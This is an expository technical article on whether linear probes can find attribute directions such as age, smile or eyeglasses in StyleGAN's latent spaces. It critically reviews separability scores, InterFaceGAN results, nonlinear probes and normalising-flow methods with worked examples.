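# Linear and nonlinear attribute directions in GAN latent spaces: when a linear probe can and cannot describe a visual feature

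## How StyleGAN makes a face, and what a linear probe is

An image generator such as StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. An attribute direction is a vector that, when added to a latent code, should change one nameable feature of the picture, such as a smile or the apparent age of a face, and leave the rest roughly the same. Researchers usually find this vector by fitting a linear classifier, or linear probe, to many codes whose pictures they have already scored for the feature. The method works well for some features and poorly for others. Most of the evidence comes from StyleGAN, a family of generators from Nvidia best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist.

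StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN has two neural networks that compete during training. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs rather than from G. Training adjusts D to increase log D(x) on real images x and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones, and adjusts G to decrease the second quantity. This requires no labels, because G is trained only to produce images that D rates as likely to be real. A GAN can therefore learn to draw smiles without anyone marking photographs as smiling.

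Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have overtaken GANs in image quality and diversity. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), they need tens to hundreds of network evaluations per image, while a GAN needs one. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still rate GANs the better choice when one-step speed and fine control through the latent code matter more than following a written prompt.

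### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN starts with a code, z, which is 512 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. In an older GAN, z would go straight into the first layer of the network that makes the image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced StyleGAN, added a mapping network before that one. The mapping network has eight fully connected layers and turns z into another vector of 512 numbers, w. The mapping is nonlinear, so it can stretch and bend the space.

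The image itself comes from the synthesis network, which has 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Oddly, w is not its starting point. Every picture starts from the same 4 × 4 block of numbers, which the network learned in training and which then stays fixed. The code w comes in from the side, at every layer. There a learned affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts w into that layer's styles: a scale and an offset for each feature map, a feature map being a grid of numbers that records where in the image some pattern occurs. The layer first normalises each feature map x to mean zero and unit variance and then applies its style:

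new x = scale × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + offset

Each style governs only one convolution, the filtering step within a layer, because the next layer normalises again and applies its own style. Different layers therefore control different features of the face. Karras and colleagues showed this by generating two faces, A and B, and copying some of B's styles into A. Styles from the coarse layers (4 × 4 and 8 × 8) transferred B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Those from the middle layers (16 × 16 and 32 × 32) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from the fine layers transferred mainly the colour scheme.

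Each layer also receives a two-dimensional array of random noise. Changing the noise moves individual hairs and alters the reflections in the eyes, but Karras and colleagues found that it does not change pose or identity. So w almost entirely determines the features that people have names for, and it makes sense to look for them there.

StyleGAN2, the successor used in much of the later work, keeps this layout but applies the styles by scaling the convolution weights. It needs only one style number per channel (a channel holds one feature map).

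### Four latent spaces

To fit a probe, a researcher has to choose where along this route to read the numbers. Researchers have used four places. The sizes below follow *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman) and are for a StyleGAN2 model at full resolution.

| Space | What one code contains | Numbers per code |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random input z | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output w | 512 |
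| W+ | a separate w for each of the 18 layers | 18 × 512 = 9,216 |
| S | the style values, one per channel | 9,088 |

Of the 9,088 values in S, 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 act in the blocks that convert feature maps to colours. In ordinary generation, all 18 layers receive the same w, so W is the subset of W+ where the 18 vectors are equal.

StyleGAN gets from W to S using only affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight, so a fixed direction in W is also a fixed direction in S. The mapping network from Z to W, however, generally turns straight lines into curves. Any claim that age has a straight direction therefore has to specify the space.

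Random z vectors follow a known distribution, but the mapping network determines where the w vectors fall, and nobody has an explicit formula for their distribution. The centre of the region they occupy gives a sort of average face. Karras and colleagues found that pulling w vectors toward this centre improves the typical image, with some loss of variety. The generator has not been trained on vectors outside the region, so the pictures it makes from them can be poor.

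### Getting a photograph into the latent space

To edit a photograph of a face, one must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. Generated faces don't need this step because their codes are already known. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) distinguishes methods that search for the code by repeated small corrections, methods that train an encoder network to predict it in a single pass, and hybrids that start the search from the encoder's prediction.

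Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched for the code that best reproduced a given photograph. They started from the average face's code, generated an image, measured how far it was from the photograph (pixel by pixel and in the features of an image-recognition network), adjusted the code to reduce the difference, and repeated. This did not give reasonable results in W. It worked once they let each of the 18 layers have its own vector, which is how W+ became the usual space for representing photographs. It worked suspiciously well, since a generator trained only on human faces could now reproduce cats, paintings and cars. The codes for cars lay about 83 units from the average face's code, compared with about 31 for faces.

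In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) studied a drawback of that flexibility. They generated a car from a code in W, inverted the picture into W+, and got back a nearly identical car. When they applied the same edits to both codes, the original edited cleanly, but the inverted copy came out with warped bodywork. Codes closer to W seem to be easier to edit but match the photograph less exactly. So their encoder predicts one w plus a small offset for each layer, which makes the codes easier to edit but the match slightly less accurate. A failed edit on a photograph is therefore weak evidence against the direction, because the inversion may be at fault.

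### Where the labels come from

StyleGAN's face models learn from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs. Karras and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr, aligned and cropped them automatically, and had crowd workers remove pictures of statues and paintings. Training uses only the images, and the attribute names come from a different dataset, CelebA.

CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Some attributes, such as Eyeglasses and Wearing Hat, are concrete, while others, such as Young and Attractive, require judgement. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, credits the labels to a professional labelling company. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a description of the labellers as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China.

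Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators independently label 1,000 CelebA images. The two disagreed on 3 images for Eyeglasses, 141 for Smiling, 169 for Young and 377 for Attractive. If they had flipped coins, they would have disagreed on about 500. Fitting a probe more carefully cannot fix labels as inconsistent as those for Attractive.

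CelebA's labels are for photographs, though, and a probe needs labels for generated faces, too many to mark by hand, so researchers label them with an image classifier. Karras and colleagues trained 40 classifiers on a high-resolution version of CelebA, one per attribute. In *InterFaceGAN*, which made probe directions a standard editing tool, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a single network to predict smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses, along with facial landmarks from which they computed the pose. The number a classifier gives an image is the image's attribute score. A StyleGAN probe for "young" therefore predicts what a classifier, trained on one group's opinions of celebrities, outputs for faces modelled on Flickr photographs. This indirectness might matter for age, though it hardly matters for eyeglasses.

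### The probe and the edit

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* for linear classifiers they fitted to the internal layers of image-recognition networks. They compared a probe to a thermometer. A probe has its own parameters to train, but training them doesn't change the network under study.

For a latent code w, a linear probe computes

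score = n · w + b

where n is a vector of the same length as w, n · w multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. A positive score means "has the attribute" and a negative one "does not". The codes with a score of exactly zero form the probe's hyperplane, a line if codes have two numbers, a plane if they have three, and a flat 511-dimensional boundary in W. The vector n stands at right angles to it and is the probe direction. If n has length 1, as is conventional, the score is also the signed distance from the code to the hyperplane.

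To fit one, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, scored them with the classifier, and for each attribute kept the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest. They trained a linear support vector machine, which places its hyperplane to leave the widest margin between two groups, on 70 per cent of these faces' codes and held back the rest for checking. They left out the faces with middling scores because the scoring classifier is unreliable on them, for instance on middle-aged faces. This is sensible, but it means that n comes entirely from extreme cases.

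The edit then takes one line:

w' = w + a n

Here a sets the strength of the edit, and a negative a removes the attribute. Suppose codes had only two numbers, and a probe for eyeglasses had n = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and b = −1. A face with code w = (2, −1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) − 1 = −0.6, so the probe classifies it as having no glasses. With a = 2, the edit adds (1.2, 1.6) and gives w' = (3.2, 0.6), which scores 1.92 + 0.48 − 1 = 1.4. A second face at (−1, 1) scores −0.8, and the same edit moves it to (0.2, 2.6), which scores 1.2. Both scores rise by exactly 2, because n · (a n) = a for any starting code when n has length 1.

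Moving the first face by (4, −3) instead, to (6, −4), leaves its score unchanged at 3.6 − 3.2 − 1 = −0.6, because the move runs parallel to the hyperplane. The picture may still have changed a great deal. W has 511 independent directions that leave the score unchanged. Directions other than n can also raise the score. For example, adding 3.33 to the first number alone also raises it by 2. Moving along n raises the score by a given amount in the shortest step, but a short step in the code need not mean a small change in the face. An edit along n can alter other attributes too, a problem called entanglement.

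This arithmetic gives only the probe's score. Whether glasses appear depends on the generator, so one has to generate the image and run the classifier on it to find out. Shen and colleagues, who set out the method first for Z, explicitly assumed that the attribute score of the generated image is proportional to the code's distance from the hyperplane. This cannot hold at every distance. In a 512-dimensional Z, fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given hyperplane through the origin, so a large value of a moves a code to places that random sampling almost never reaches. When Shen and colleagues moved codes that far in an older GAN, the result no longer looked like the same person.

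### Why should there be a direction at all?

The generator learned from unlabelled photographs to produce images that a discriminator would classify as real. The label "young" comes from a scheme that other people created for other pictures, so it is not obvious why a single straight direction in the generator's latent space should correspond to it.

Karras and colleagues offered a partial reason. The distribution of z is fixed and has no gaps. If the training photographs include long-haired women and short-haired people of both sexes but no long-haired men, the map from z to images must bend to leave out that combination, and hair length and sex no longer vary along straight lines in Z. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap there and undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues supposed that training pushes it to do this, since realistic images should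 be easier to make from a code whose factors are already separate. Their finding that a hyperplane divides attributes better in W than in Z fits this account.

It is still a conjecture about what training favours, and it applies to the factors that best organise the photographs. Hair length is plausibly one of those factors, but attractiveness, as 50 people in their twenties judged it, is much less likely to be.

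Moving in a straight line from one code to another changes the picture gradually. From this, Shen and colleagues assumed that every yes-or-no attribute has a hyperplane as its boundary, and then tested the assumption. The test was necessary because the picture would change just as gradually across a curved boundary.

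## Linear separability and how it is measured

An attribute is linearly separable in a latent space when a single hyperplane separates all the codes whose images have the attribute from all those whose images do not. This means there is a vector n and a constant b such that n · w + b is positive whenever the image generated from a code w has the attribute, and negative whenever it does not. The definition concerns only which side of the hyperplane each code is on, so an attribute can be separable even if it strengthens in jumps, or weakens a little, as a code moves away from the hyperplane, as long as it never switches from present to absent.

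Even very simple arrangements of codes may not be linearly separable. Suppose again that codes have only two numbers, and that the generator draws glasses for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the codes with glasses from those without. If two points lie on the same side of a line, so does the point halfway between them, and here both pairs have the same halfway point, (0, 0), which cannot be on both sides. A curve can separate them. "Middle-aged" is also not linearly separable if age varies along one direction, because the codes that lack the attribute lie at both ends and a single cut cannot separate both ends from the middle.

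No real attribute is perfectly linearly separable, if only because the classifier that labels the images makes mistakes. Researchers therefore measure how close an attribute comes, usually by the share of latent codes that the best hyperplane they can find puts on the correct side. That share means little unless you know how many codes were used and how many dimensions each one has.

### Separating codes by luck

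With few enough codes, a hyperplane can separate labels that have no meaning at all. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out exactly how often this happens. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (in a plane, this means that no three of them lie on one line), and label each one by tossing a coin. There are 2^N possible labellings, and the number that a hyperplane can separate is

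2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the corners of a square, the two that fail are the glasses example above and its reverse.

Every labelling is separable when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half are when N = 2(d + 1). When d is large, the separable fraction drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none around N = 2(d + 1), which is why people summarise the theorem as "about 2d points". In W, where d is 512, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate 900 codes with labels assigned by fair coin tosses. For 1,200 codes, the chance is below one in a million.

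A researcher who separated 500 smiling and unsmiling faces in W would therefore have learned nothing about smiles. The same is true in W+, where each code has 9,216 numbers, for up to roughly 18,000 codes, provided that the codes spread out over all those dimensions. Codes from ordinary generation occupy only 512 dimensions. Researchers can avoid the problem by using far more codes than 2d, or by measuring accuracy only on held-out codes, which played no part in the fit.

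### StyleGAN's separability score

Karras and colleagues devised a measure that reduces the separability of a whole latent space to one number. They generated 200,000 images and ran an attribute classifier on each. They sorted the images by classifier confidence and discarded the less confident half, leaving 100,000 labelled codes. They fitted a linear support vector machine to these codes, using z for a traditional generator and w for StyleGAN, and recorded which side of the hyperplane each code fell on. They repeated this for all 40 CelebA attributes.

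For each attribute they calculated how much uncertainty about the classifier's label remains once one knows the code's side. The quantity is called conditional entropy:

H(Y|X) = − Σ p(x, y) ln p(y|x)

X is the side of the hyperplane, Y is the classifier's label, and the sum runs over the four combinations of the two. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. H is 0 if the sides match the labels perfectly, and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, if half the codes on each side have the attribute, because knowing the side then doesn't help predict the label. If 50,000 codes lie on each side and 1 per cent of the codes on each side have the wrong label for it, then H = −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats.

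The final score is exp(H₁ + H₂ + … + H₄₀). Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each attribute multiplies the score by a factor between 1 and 2. A perfect space scores 1, and the worst possible score is 2^40, about a trillion. The table gives Karras and colleagues' results for face generators trained on FFHQ, along with the total entropy, calculated by taking the logarithm of each score.

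| Generator | Space | Score (lower is better) | Total over 40 attributes, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 10.78 | 2.38 |
| Traditional, with an 8-layer mapping network added | Z | 170.29 | 5.14 |
| The same network | W | 6.52 | 1.87 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 9.88 | 2.29 |
| Style-based, 1-layer mapping network | W | 6.81 | 1.92 |
| Style-based, 2-layer mapping network | W | 6.25 | 1.83 |
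| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network (StyleGAN) | W | 3.79 | 1.33 |

The scores 10.78 and 3.79 come from two different networks. The first is for the Z of a traditional generator that feeds z straight into its first layer, and the second is for the W of the finished StyleGAN. Karras and colleagues did not publish a score for the finished StyleGAN's Z. They did score both spaces in a traditional generator with a mapping network added, where the gap is far larger, at 170.29 for Z and 6.52 for W.

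*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2. The documentation for the StyleGAN2 code gives a second such comparison, listing separability scores of 154.2 and 4.27 for one face model, presumably for Z and W in that order. StyleGAN2 makes better pictures than StyleGAN, but its score of 4.27 is slightly worse than StyleGAN's 3.79, so better pictures do not always come with more separable attributes.

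The generator with the much worse separability score, 170.29, made slightly better images than the one that scored 10.78. When a mapping network sits between z and the image layers, those layers never receive z directly, and nothing in training rewards an orderly Z. A hyperplane may therefore fail to separate an attribute in Z only because of how the mapping network bends the space, and the same attribute may be nearly separable in W, the mapping network's output.

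Adding layers to the mapping network also improves separability. With no mapping layers, the style-based generator scores 9.88, hardly better than the traditional one, so the style-based design alone does little for separability. The score falls to 6.81 with one layer and 3.79 with eight. These results fit Karras and colleagues' conjecture that training favours a W in which attributes vary independently, but each score comes from a single trained network, and they don't report the variation between training runs.

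Smoothness is measured separately, as the average visible change over a very small step on the straight line between two codes. Adding the noise inputs more than halved this figure in W, from 446.2 to 200.5, but separability barely improved, from 3.61 to 3.54. A generator can therefore become much smoother without the boundaries between attributes becoming much flatter.

### What a score of 3.79 leaves open

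A total of 1.33 nats, spread evenly over 40 attributes, is 0.033 nats per attribute. For an attribute that half the faces have, this corresponds to a hyperplane that classifies about 99.5 per cent of faces correctly, which appears to be a very good result for linear probes.

The total may be spread unevenly across the 40 attributes, though. One balanced attribute with no separation contributes 0.69 nats. That leaves 0.64 nats for the other 39, or 0.016 each, which they could achieve with accuracies near 99.8 per cent. StyleGAN's score is therefore compatible with a complete failure on one attribute, such as Attractive, but not on two, which would contribute 1.39 nats. Milder failures could affect more attributes. If four balanced attributes had 90 per cent accuracy and the other 36 were perfect, the total would be 1.30 nats, close to StyleGAN's. Karras and colleagues published only the total,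 so we can't tell from it whether age in particular is separable.

Rare attributes cause a different problem, because their conditional entropy is low even when the probe fails to detect them. Suppose 1 per cent of faces have some attribute, and the probe puts every code on the "no" side. The label was never very uncertain, so the conditional entropy is only 0.056 nats. A probe that is right 99 per cent of the time about an attribute that half the faces have gives the same value. CelebA's list includes attributes that few faces have, and each of them can add a small number to the total whether or not W contains any direction for it.

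One could correct for this by dividing each attribute's conditional entropy by H(Y), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the code. The useless probe for the rare attribute would then score 1, the worst value, and the good probe for the balanced attribute would score 0.056 / 0.693 = 0.08. The scores would also need to be reported separately for each attribute, since an average could still hide a failure.

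Karras and colleagues fitted the hyperplane to 100,000 points and then classified those same points, with no held-out set. This matters little in 512 dimensions, because Cover's limit is about 1,000 points and a hyperplane can hardly fit chance patterns in a hundred times as many. Discarding half of the images matters more, because the classifier was least sure of those images, and they are also likely to be the ones nearest to any boundary.

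### What happens when the ambiguous faces come back

InterFaceGAN's accuracies indicate roughly how much the discarded images matter. Shen and colleagues fitted each hyperplane to 14,000 faces with extreme scores, then tested it on the 6,000 extreme faces they had held back and on the 480,000 faces with scores in between. The figures below are for the Z space of Progressive GAN (PGGAN), StyleGAN's predecessor at Nvidia, and come from the first version of the work, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019).

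| Attribute | Accuracy on held-out extremes (%) | Accuracy on the other 480,000 faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose (left or right) | 100.0 | 90.3 |
| Gender | 98.7 | 84.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 80.1 |
| Smile | 96.9 | 78.5 |
| Age | 97.9 | 75.3 |

Shen and colleagues concluded from these results that a hyperplane separates the two groups well for each attribute. This is clearly true for the extremes. Cover's theorem doesn't undermine the result, because 14,000 codes in 512 dimensions are far too many to be separable under arbitrary labels, and the other 6,000 were held out. The conclusion is generous for the other faces. Guessing is 50 per cent accurate for a balanced attribute, so the hyperplane's accuracy for age is only about halfway between chance and 100 per cent.

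The result for eyeglasses may be worse than the table suggests. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces partly because PGGAN rarely produces glasses. If fewer than 19.9 per cent of the faces have them, answering "no glasses" every time would be more accurate than the reported 80.1 per cent.

One should expect a drop of this kind when only extreme scores are kept, even if the probe direction is fairly mediocre. Suppose an attribute score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance, one that varies along the probe direction and one that contains everything the probe misses. The hyperplane then classifies 75 per cent of all faces correctly. The same hyperplane's accuracy rises to 87.5 per cent if the less extreme half of the scores is discarded, and to 99 per cent if only the top and bottom 2 per cent are kept, as in InterFaceGAN's protocol. An attribute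 can therefore look almost perfectly separable even when the probe misses half of its variation. The real figures for age, 97.9 and 75.3 per cent, are close to the 99 and 75 per cent in this example.

StyleGAN's W looks rather better under the same model. A balanced attribute with 87.5 per cent accuracy on the more confident half of the images adds 0.38 nats to the total, so at most three of the 40 attributes could have accuracy that low without pushing it past 1.33.

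### Ambiguous labels or a bent boundary?

The probe's errors could have two causes. The labels could be wrong, because the classifier is unreliable on faces of about 45. If it calls one such face young and a nearly identical one old, no boundary can get both right except by memorising them. Or the true boundary could be curved, so that a flat one puts some clearly young faces on the old side and some clearly old faces on the young side. The difference matters for editing pictures because label errors would leave the direction roughly right, while a curved boundary would mean that the best direction depends on the starting latent code.

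When Shen and colleagues extended the work to StyleGAN, hyperplanes in both Z and W classified held-out extremes well. On the remaining faces, W did much better than Z, and also better than PGGAN's Z. (They plotted these accuracies as bars without giving the values.) They suggested that the poor result in Z might come from inaccurate labels on ambiguous faces.

Their own comparison of Z and W counts against this as a full explanation. In StyleGAN, each z maps to one w, which the generator turns into one face, and the classifier gives that face one score. Ambiguous faces and classifier mistakes are therefore equally common in both spaces, so they cannot explain why a hyperplane does worse in Z than in W. Most of the difference presumably comes from the shape of the boundary in Z, which the mapping network partly flattens. The comparison does not show how much of the remaining error in W comes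 from the labels.

The order of the attributes in the PGGAN table gives some support to the label explanation. Pose had the highest accuracy on the in-between faces and age the lowest, even though head pose varies as gradually as age and many faces look almost straight at the camera. Shen and colleagues computed pose from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which a network can locate precisely, whereas their age score came from a classifier trained on people's judgments of who is young. This difference in precision could explain the 15-point gap, but so could a straighter boundary for pose.

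The hyperplane's position may also account for some of the lost accuracy. The fit used equal numbers of faces with and without each attribute, all of them extreme, so the hyperplane lies somewhere between the two groups. The classifier's label may change at a different point. In that case, shifting the hyperplane by changing the constant b would recover some of the accuracy without changing the probe direction.

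Several experiments would help to separate these causes:

- Refit b alone on a random sample of all the faces, keeping n. Any gain comes from bad placement.
- Have several people label a few thousand of the in-between faces, and keep those on which they agree. If the hyperplane still puts many of these on the wrong side, ambiguity is not to blame.
- Fit a nonlinear probe to the same codes and compare the two on held-out faces of every kind. Labels that are pure noise limit both probes equally, so a clear win for the nonlinear one points to a curved boundary.

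A classifier always gives the same picture the same score, so its mistakes are not random, and a flexible probe with enough examples can learn them. If the classifier tends to call bald men old, a nonlinear probe may outperform a linear one by learning to detect baldness. One would want to check the probe's answers against a second classifier or human judgments before concluding that apparent age itself has a curved boundary.

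### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

In *Learning Non-Linear Disentangled Editing for StyleGAN*, Yao, Newson and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes. They sampled 500,000 random codes for StyleGAN2, generated the faces, and labelled them with an image classifier trained on all 40 CelebA attributes. They then trained a single linear layer and a three-layer probe to predict the labels from the codes. The three-layer probe had a nonlinear function between its layers that sets negative values to zero. It had higher precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are correct), recall (the share of faces with the attribute that it finds) and F1, which combines the two.

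These measures are a good choice because a probe that always answers "no" has a recall of zero, however rare the attribute is. There are also plenty of codes, since 500,000 in a 512-dimensional space is nearly 500 times Cover's limit for the linear probe. Both probes learned from the same labels, so ordinary label noise should have lowered the scores of both.

Yao and colleagues inferred that the linear hypothesis "is not appropriate" for the latent space, but they gave no figures, either overall or for single attributes, so the conclusion is too strong. A three-layer network can do everything a linear layer can and more, so with half a million examples it should perform somewhat better even if the boundaries are very nearly flat. The linear probe would be a good approximation if the network gained half a point over it, but not if it gained ten. It also matters whether the gain was spread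 over all 40 attributes or came from a handful. The comparison is decent evidence that the boundaries are not perfectly flat, but few people would have expected them to be, and it doesn't show how curved they are.

The nonlinear probe was used in training an editing network. *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* (2021), a related paper by the same group, also used a three-layer probe, but in W+. It obtained latent codes by running an encoder on the photographs in CelebA-HQ, the high-resolution version of CelebA, and took its labels from the dataset's annotations rather than from an image classifier.

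### Straightening the space first

Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* that flat boundaries are inaccurate in W+. They trained a network T that maps each W+ code to a new position in a space of the same size, called W*, and then fitted ordinary hyperplanes there instead of using a nonlinear probe.

T is a normalising flow, a type of invertible network. Each step splits the code's numbers into two groups and leaves the first unchanged. A small network uses the first group to compute how much to scale and shift each number in the second. Because the first group is unchanged, one can recompute those amounts and undo the step exactly. W* therefore contains the same information as W+, arranged differently. A hyperplane in W* generally corresponds to a curved surface in W+, so T followed by a linear probe is in effect a nonlinear probe on the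 original codes.

To train T, Shukor and colleagues first fitted a linear classifier in W+ for each of 40 attributes and froze the classifiers. They then trained T to place the codes on the correct side of these fixed hyperplanes and as far from them as possible. Another loss term penalised edits to one attribute that altered the others. They obtained the codes by passing the 30,000 photographs in CelebA-HQ through a StyleGAN2 encoder, and took the labels from CelebA.

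For the test, they fitted new support vector machines in each space on 12,000 codes and validated them on another 3,000.

| Accuracy over the 40 attributes | W+ (%) | W* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 63.5 | 79.6 |
| Mean | 83.4 | 91.6 |
| Highest | 97.9 | 99.1 |

With 3,000 validation codes, sampling error changes a single accuracy by at most a point or two, so it does not explain the improvement. The average error falls by about half, from 16.6 to 8.4 per cent. Accuracy in W+ also varies widely, from an attribute that a hyperplane barely predicts to one that it predicts almost perfectly. Shukor and colleagues did not name either attribute. The one with the highest accuracy might simply be rare, because always answering "no" would be 97.9 per cent accurate for an attribute that 2.1 per cent of the faces have.

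Whether the gain shows curvature depends on which photographs were used to train T. Shukor and colleagues held out 3,000 codes from the training of the support vector machines, but did not state whether they also held them out from the training of T. If T was trained on all 30,000 photographs, its training had already used the labels of those 3,000 to push each code toward its correct side. The 91.6 per cent would then be partly a training accuracy, which a sufficiently flexible flow can bring arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even with random labels.

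In the 9,216 dimensions of W+, a hyperplane can separate about 18,000 codes by chance, well above the 12,000 used for training. If those codes vary in all of those dimensions, some hyperplane would fit their labels perfectly even if the labels were random, so a perfect fit would prove nothing about faces. The 83.4 per cent figure is meaningful because it comes from held-out codes. But it probably understates how well a hyperplane can do in W+, since a fit with so much freedom picks up accidents of the training set along with the real pattern. Training on more photographs might raise the figure without any nonlinear transformation of the space.

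This could also produce a gain in W* in another way. If T only stretched W+ along the 40 directions that the frozen classifiers use, the change would be purely linear and every flat boundary would stay flat. The new support vector machines would still do better, because they maximize the gap between two groups, and the gap would now be widest along the useful directions. Some of the 8.2 points may come from this effect. A smaller test in the same paper is consistent with a modest benefit. When Shukor and colleagues fitted sparse linear regressions to 2,000 codes, the error fell only from 0.33 in W+ to 0.30 in W*.

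The experiment would be much more informative if T were trained without the validation photographs and compared with a second T, trained on the same labels, that could only multiply each code by an invertible matrix. This restricted version could stretch and rotate W+ but not bend it, so any accuracy the full flow added would be a fair measure of how curved the boundaries are.

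## Three meanings of "linear", and how each can fail

The literature uses "linear" for three different claims about an attribute. One is that a flat boundary separates the codes whose images have the attribute from those whose images don't. Editing faces along a probe direction also requires the attribute to respond predictably as the code moves. In the table, f(w) is the attribute score of the image generated from w, shifted so that a positive score means the attribute is present.

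| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flat boundary | f(w) > 0 exactly when n · w + b > 0 |
| Even scale | f(w) = λ(n · w + b), for some constant λ > 0 |
| Same vector | f(w + v) − f(w) = c, for one vector v, one amount c > 0 and every code w |

If the even scale holds exactly, the other two claims follow. The score changes sign at the hyperplane, and adding n, which has length 1, raises the score by λ from any starting code. This may be why papers don't separate the claims. Shen and colleagues assumed a flat boundary and concluded that the score should be proportional to the signed distance because both change sign at the same place. But matching signs don't establish proportionality, since a separable attribute can still strengthen in jumps or level off.

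Examples with two numbers per code show that one of these claims can hold while another fails. Take f(w) = w₁ / (1 + |w₁|). The boundary is the straight line w₁ = 0, but the scale is uneven. A step of 1 along w₁ raises the score by 0.5 from w₁ = 0, but by only 0.03 from w₁ = 4. Eyeglasses may behave like this, since the attribute can't increase much once a face clearly has glasses.

With f(w) = w₁(1 + w₂²), the boundary is again the line w₁ = 0, but the same-vector claim fails. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 1 when w₂ is 0 and by 10 when w₂ is 3. A large enough step along w₁ still adds the attribute to any face, but the step needed for a given change in score depends on w₂.

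The same-vector claim can also hold when the boundary is curved. If f(w) = w₁ − w₂², the boundary is a parabola, but adding (1, 0) to any code raises the score by exactly 1. The shortest path to the boundary differs from code to code, but moving along (1, 0) reaches it from any code. A linear probe would find this direction if the codes lie symmetrically about w₂ = 0. So a good fixed direction may still exist when a flat boundary fits poorly.

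### An attribute that lies in the middle

All three claims fail in the following example, where each code is a single number, w. Let w follow a standard normal distribution, and let the attribute be present when w lies between −0.674 and 0.674, which is true of half of all codes. A linear probe on a single number is a threshold. The best one predicts the attribute whenever w is below 0.674 (its mirror image does equally well). It correctly classifies every code that has the attribute and the quarter of codes above 0.674, but misclassifies the quarter below −0.674, so its accuracy is 75 per cent.

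Editing along this direction can remove the attribute from more faces than it adds it to, even though someone who saw only that figure might think the direction rough but usable. According to the probe, lowering w should add the attribute. If an edit subtracts 1 from every code, the 20 per cent of faces that started between 0.674 and 1.674 gain the attribute, but the 38 per cent that started between −0.674 and 0.326 lose it. The share of faces with the attribute falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

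The other 511 numbers in a code don't help the probe if they are unrelated to the attribute. For any fixed values of those numbers, a hyperplane amounts to a threshold on w, and no threshold is more than 75 per cent accurate.

The problem also shows up when only the extreme scores are tested. If the score falls steadily with distance from zero, the highest-scoring codes all lie near zero, and the lowest-scoring ones are split evenly between the two tails. A threshold can separate the middle from only one tail, so it again gets about 75 per cent right. Shen and colleagues' accuracies of more than 95 per cent on PGGAN's extremes are therefore strong evidence against this shape for any of their five attributes. They are weaker evidence against a lopsided version, because if one tail contained only a tenth of the lowest scores, a hyperplane could misclassify that whole tail and still classify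 about 95 per cent of the extremes correctly.

### Why the missing long-haired men bend Z

Karras and colleagues argue that features must be bent in Z. Their argument does not prove that features are straight in W, although people often cite it as though it did. In their illustration, the training photographs lack long-haired men, while z comes from a fixed distribution without gaps. A well-trained generator produces each combination of features about as often as the photographs contain it, so no sizeable part of Z can produce long-haired men, and the map from Z to features has to bend to exclude them. The map from W does not have to bend for this reason, because W can have a gap where long-haired men would be.

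A simple calculation shows why the map has to be nonlinear. Suppose masculinity and hair length both had an even scale in Z. Shen and colleagues worked out that the scores would then follow a joint normal distribution, which gives every combination some probability. If the two features were uncorrelated, and half the faces were male and half had long hair, a quarter of all faces would be long-haired men. Even at a correlation of −0.9, 7 per cent would be. The share reaches zero only at a correlation of −1, where each feature fully determines the other.

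The same reasoning applies when nothing is missing. If an attribute has an even scale in Z, its scores must be normally distributed. So if the scores of real photographs are not normally distributed, a generator that reproduces the photographs faithfully can't have an even scale for that attribute in Z. This is probably the case for eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues gave a similar reason for W's better accuracy, which is that real attributes may not be normally distributed and W can fit whatever distribution they have.

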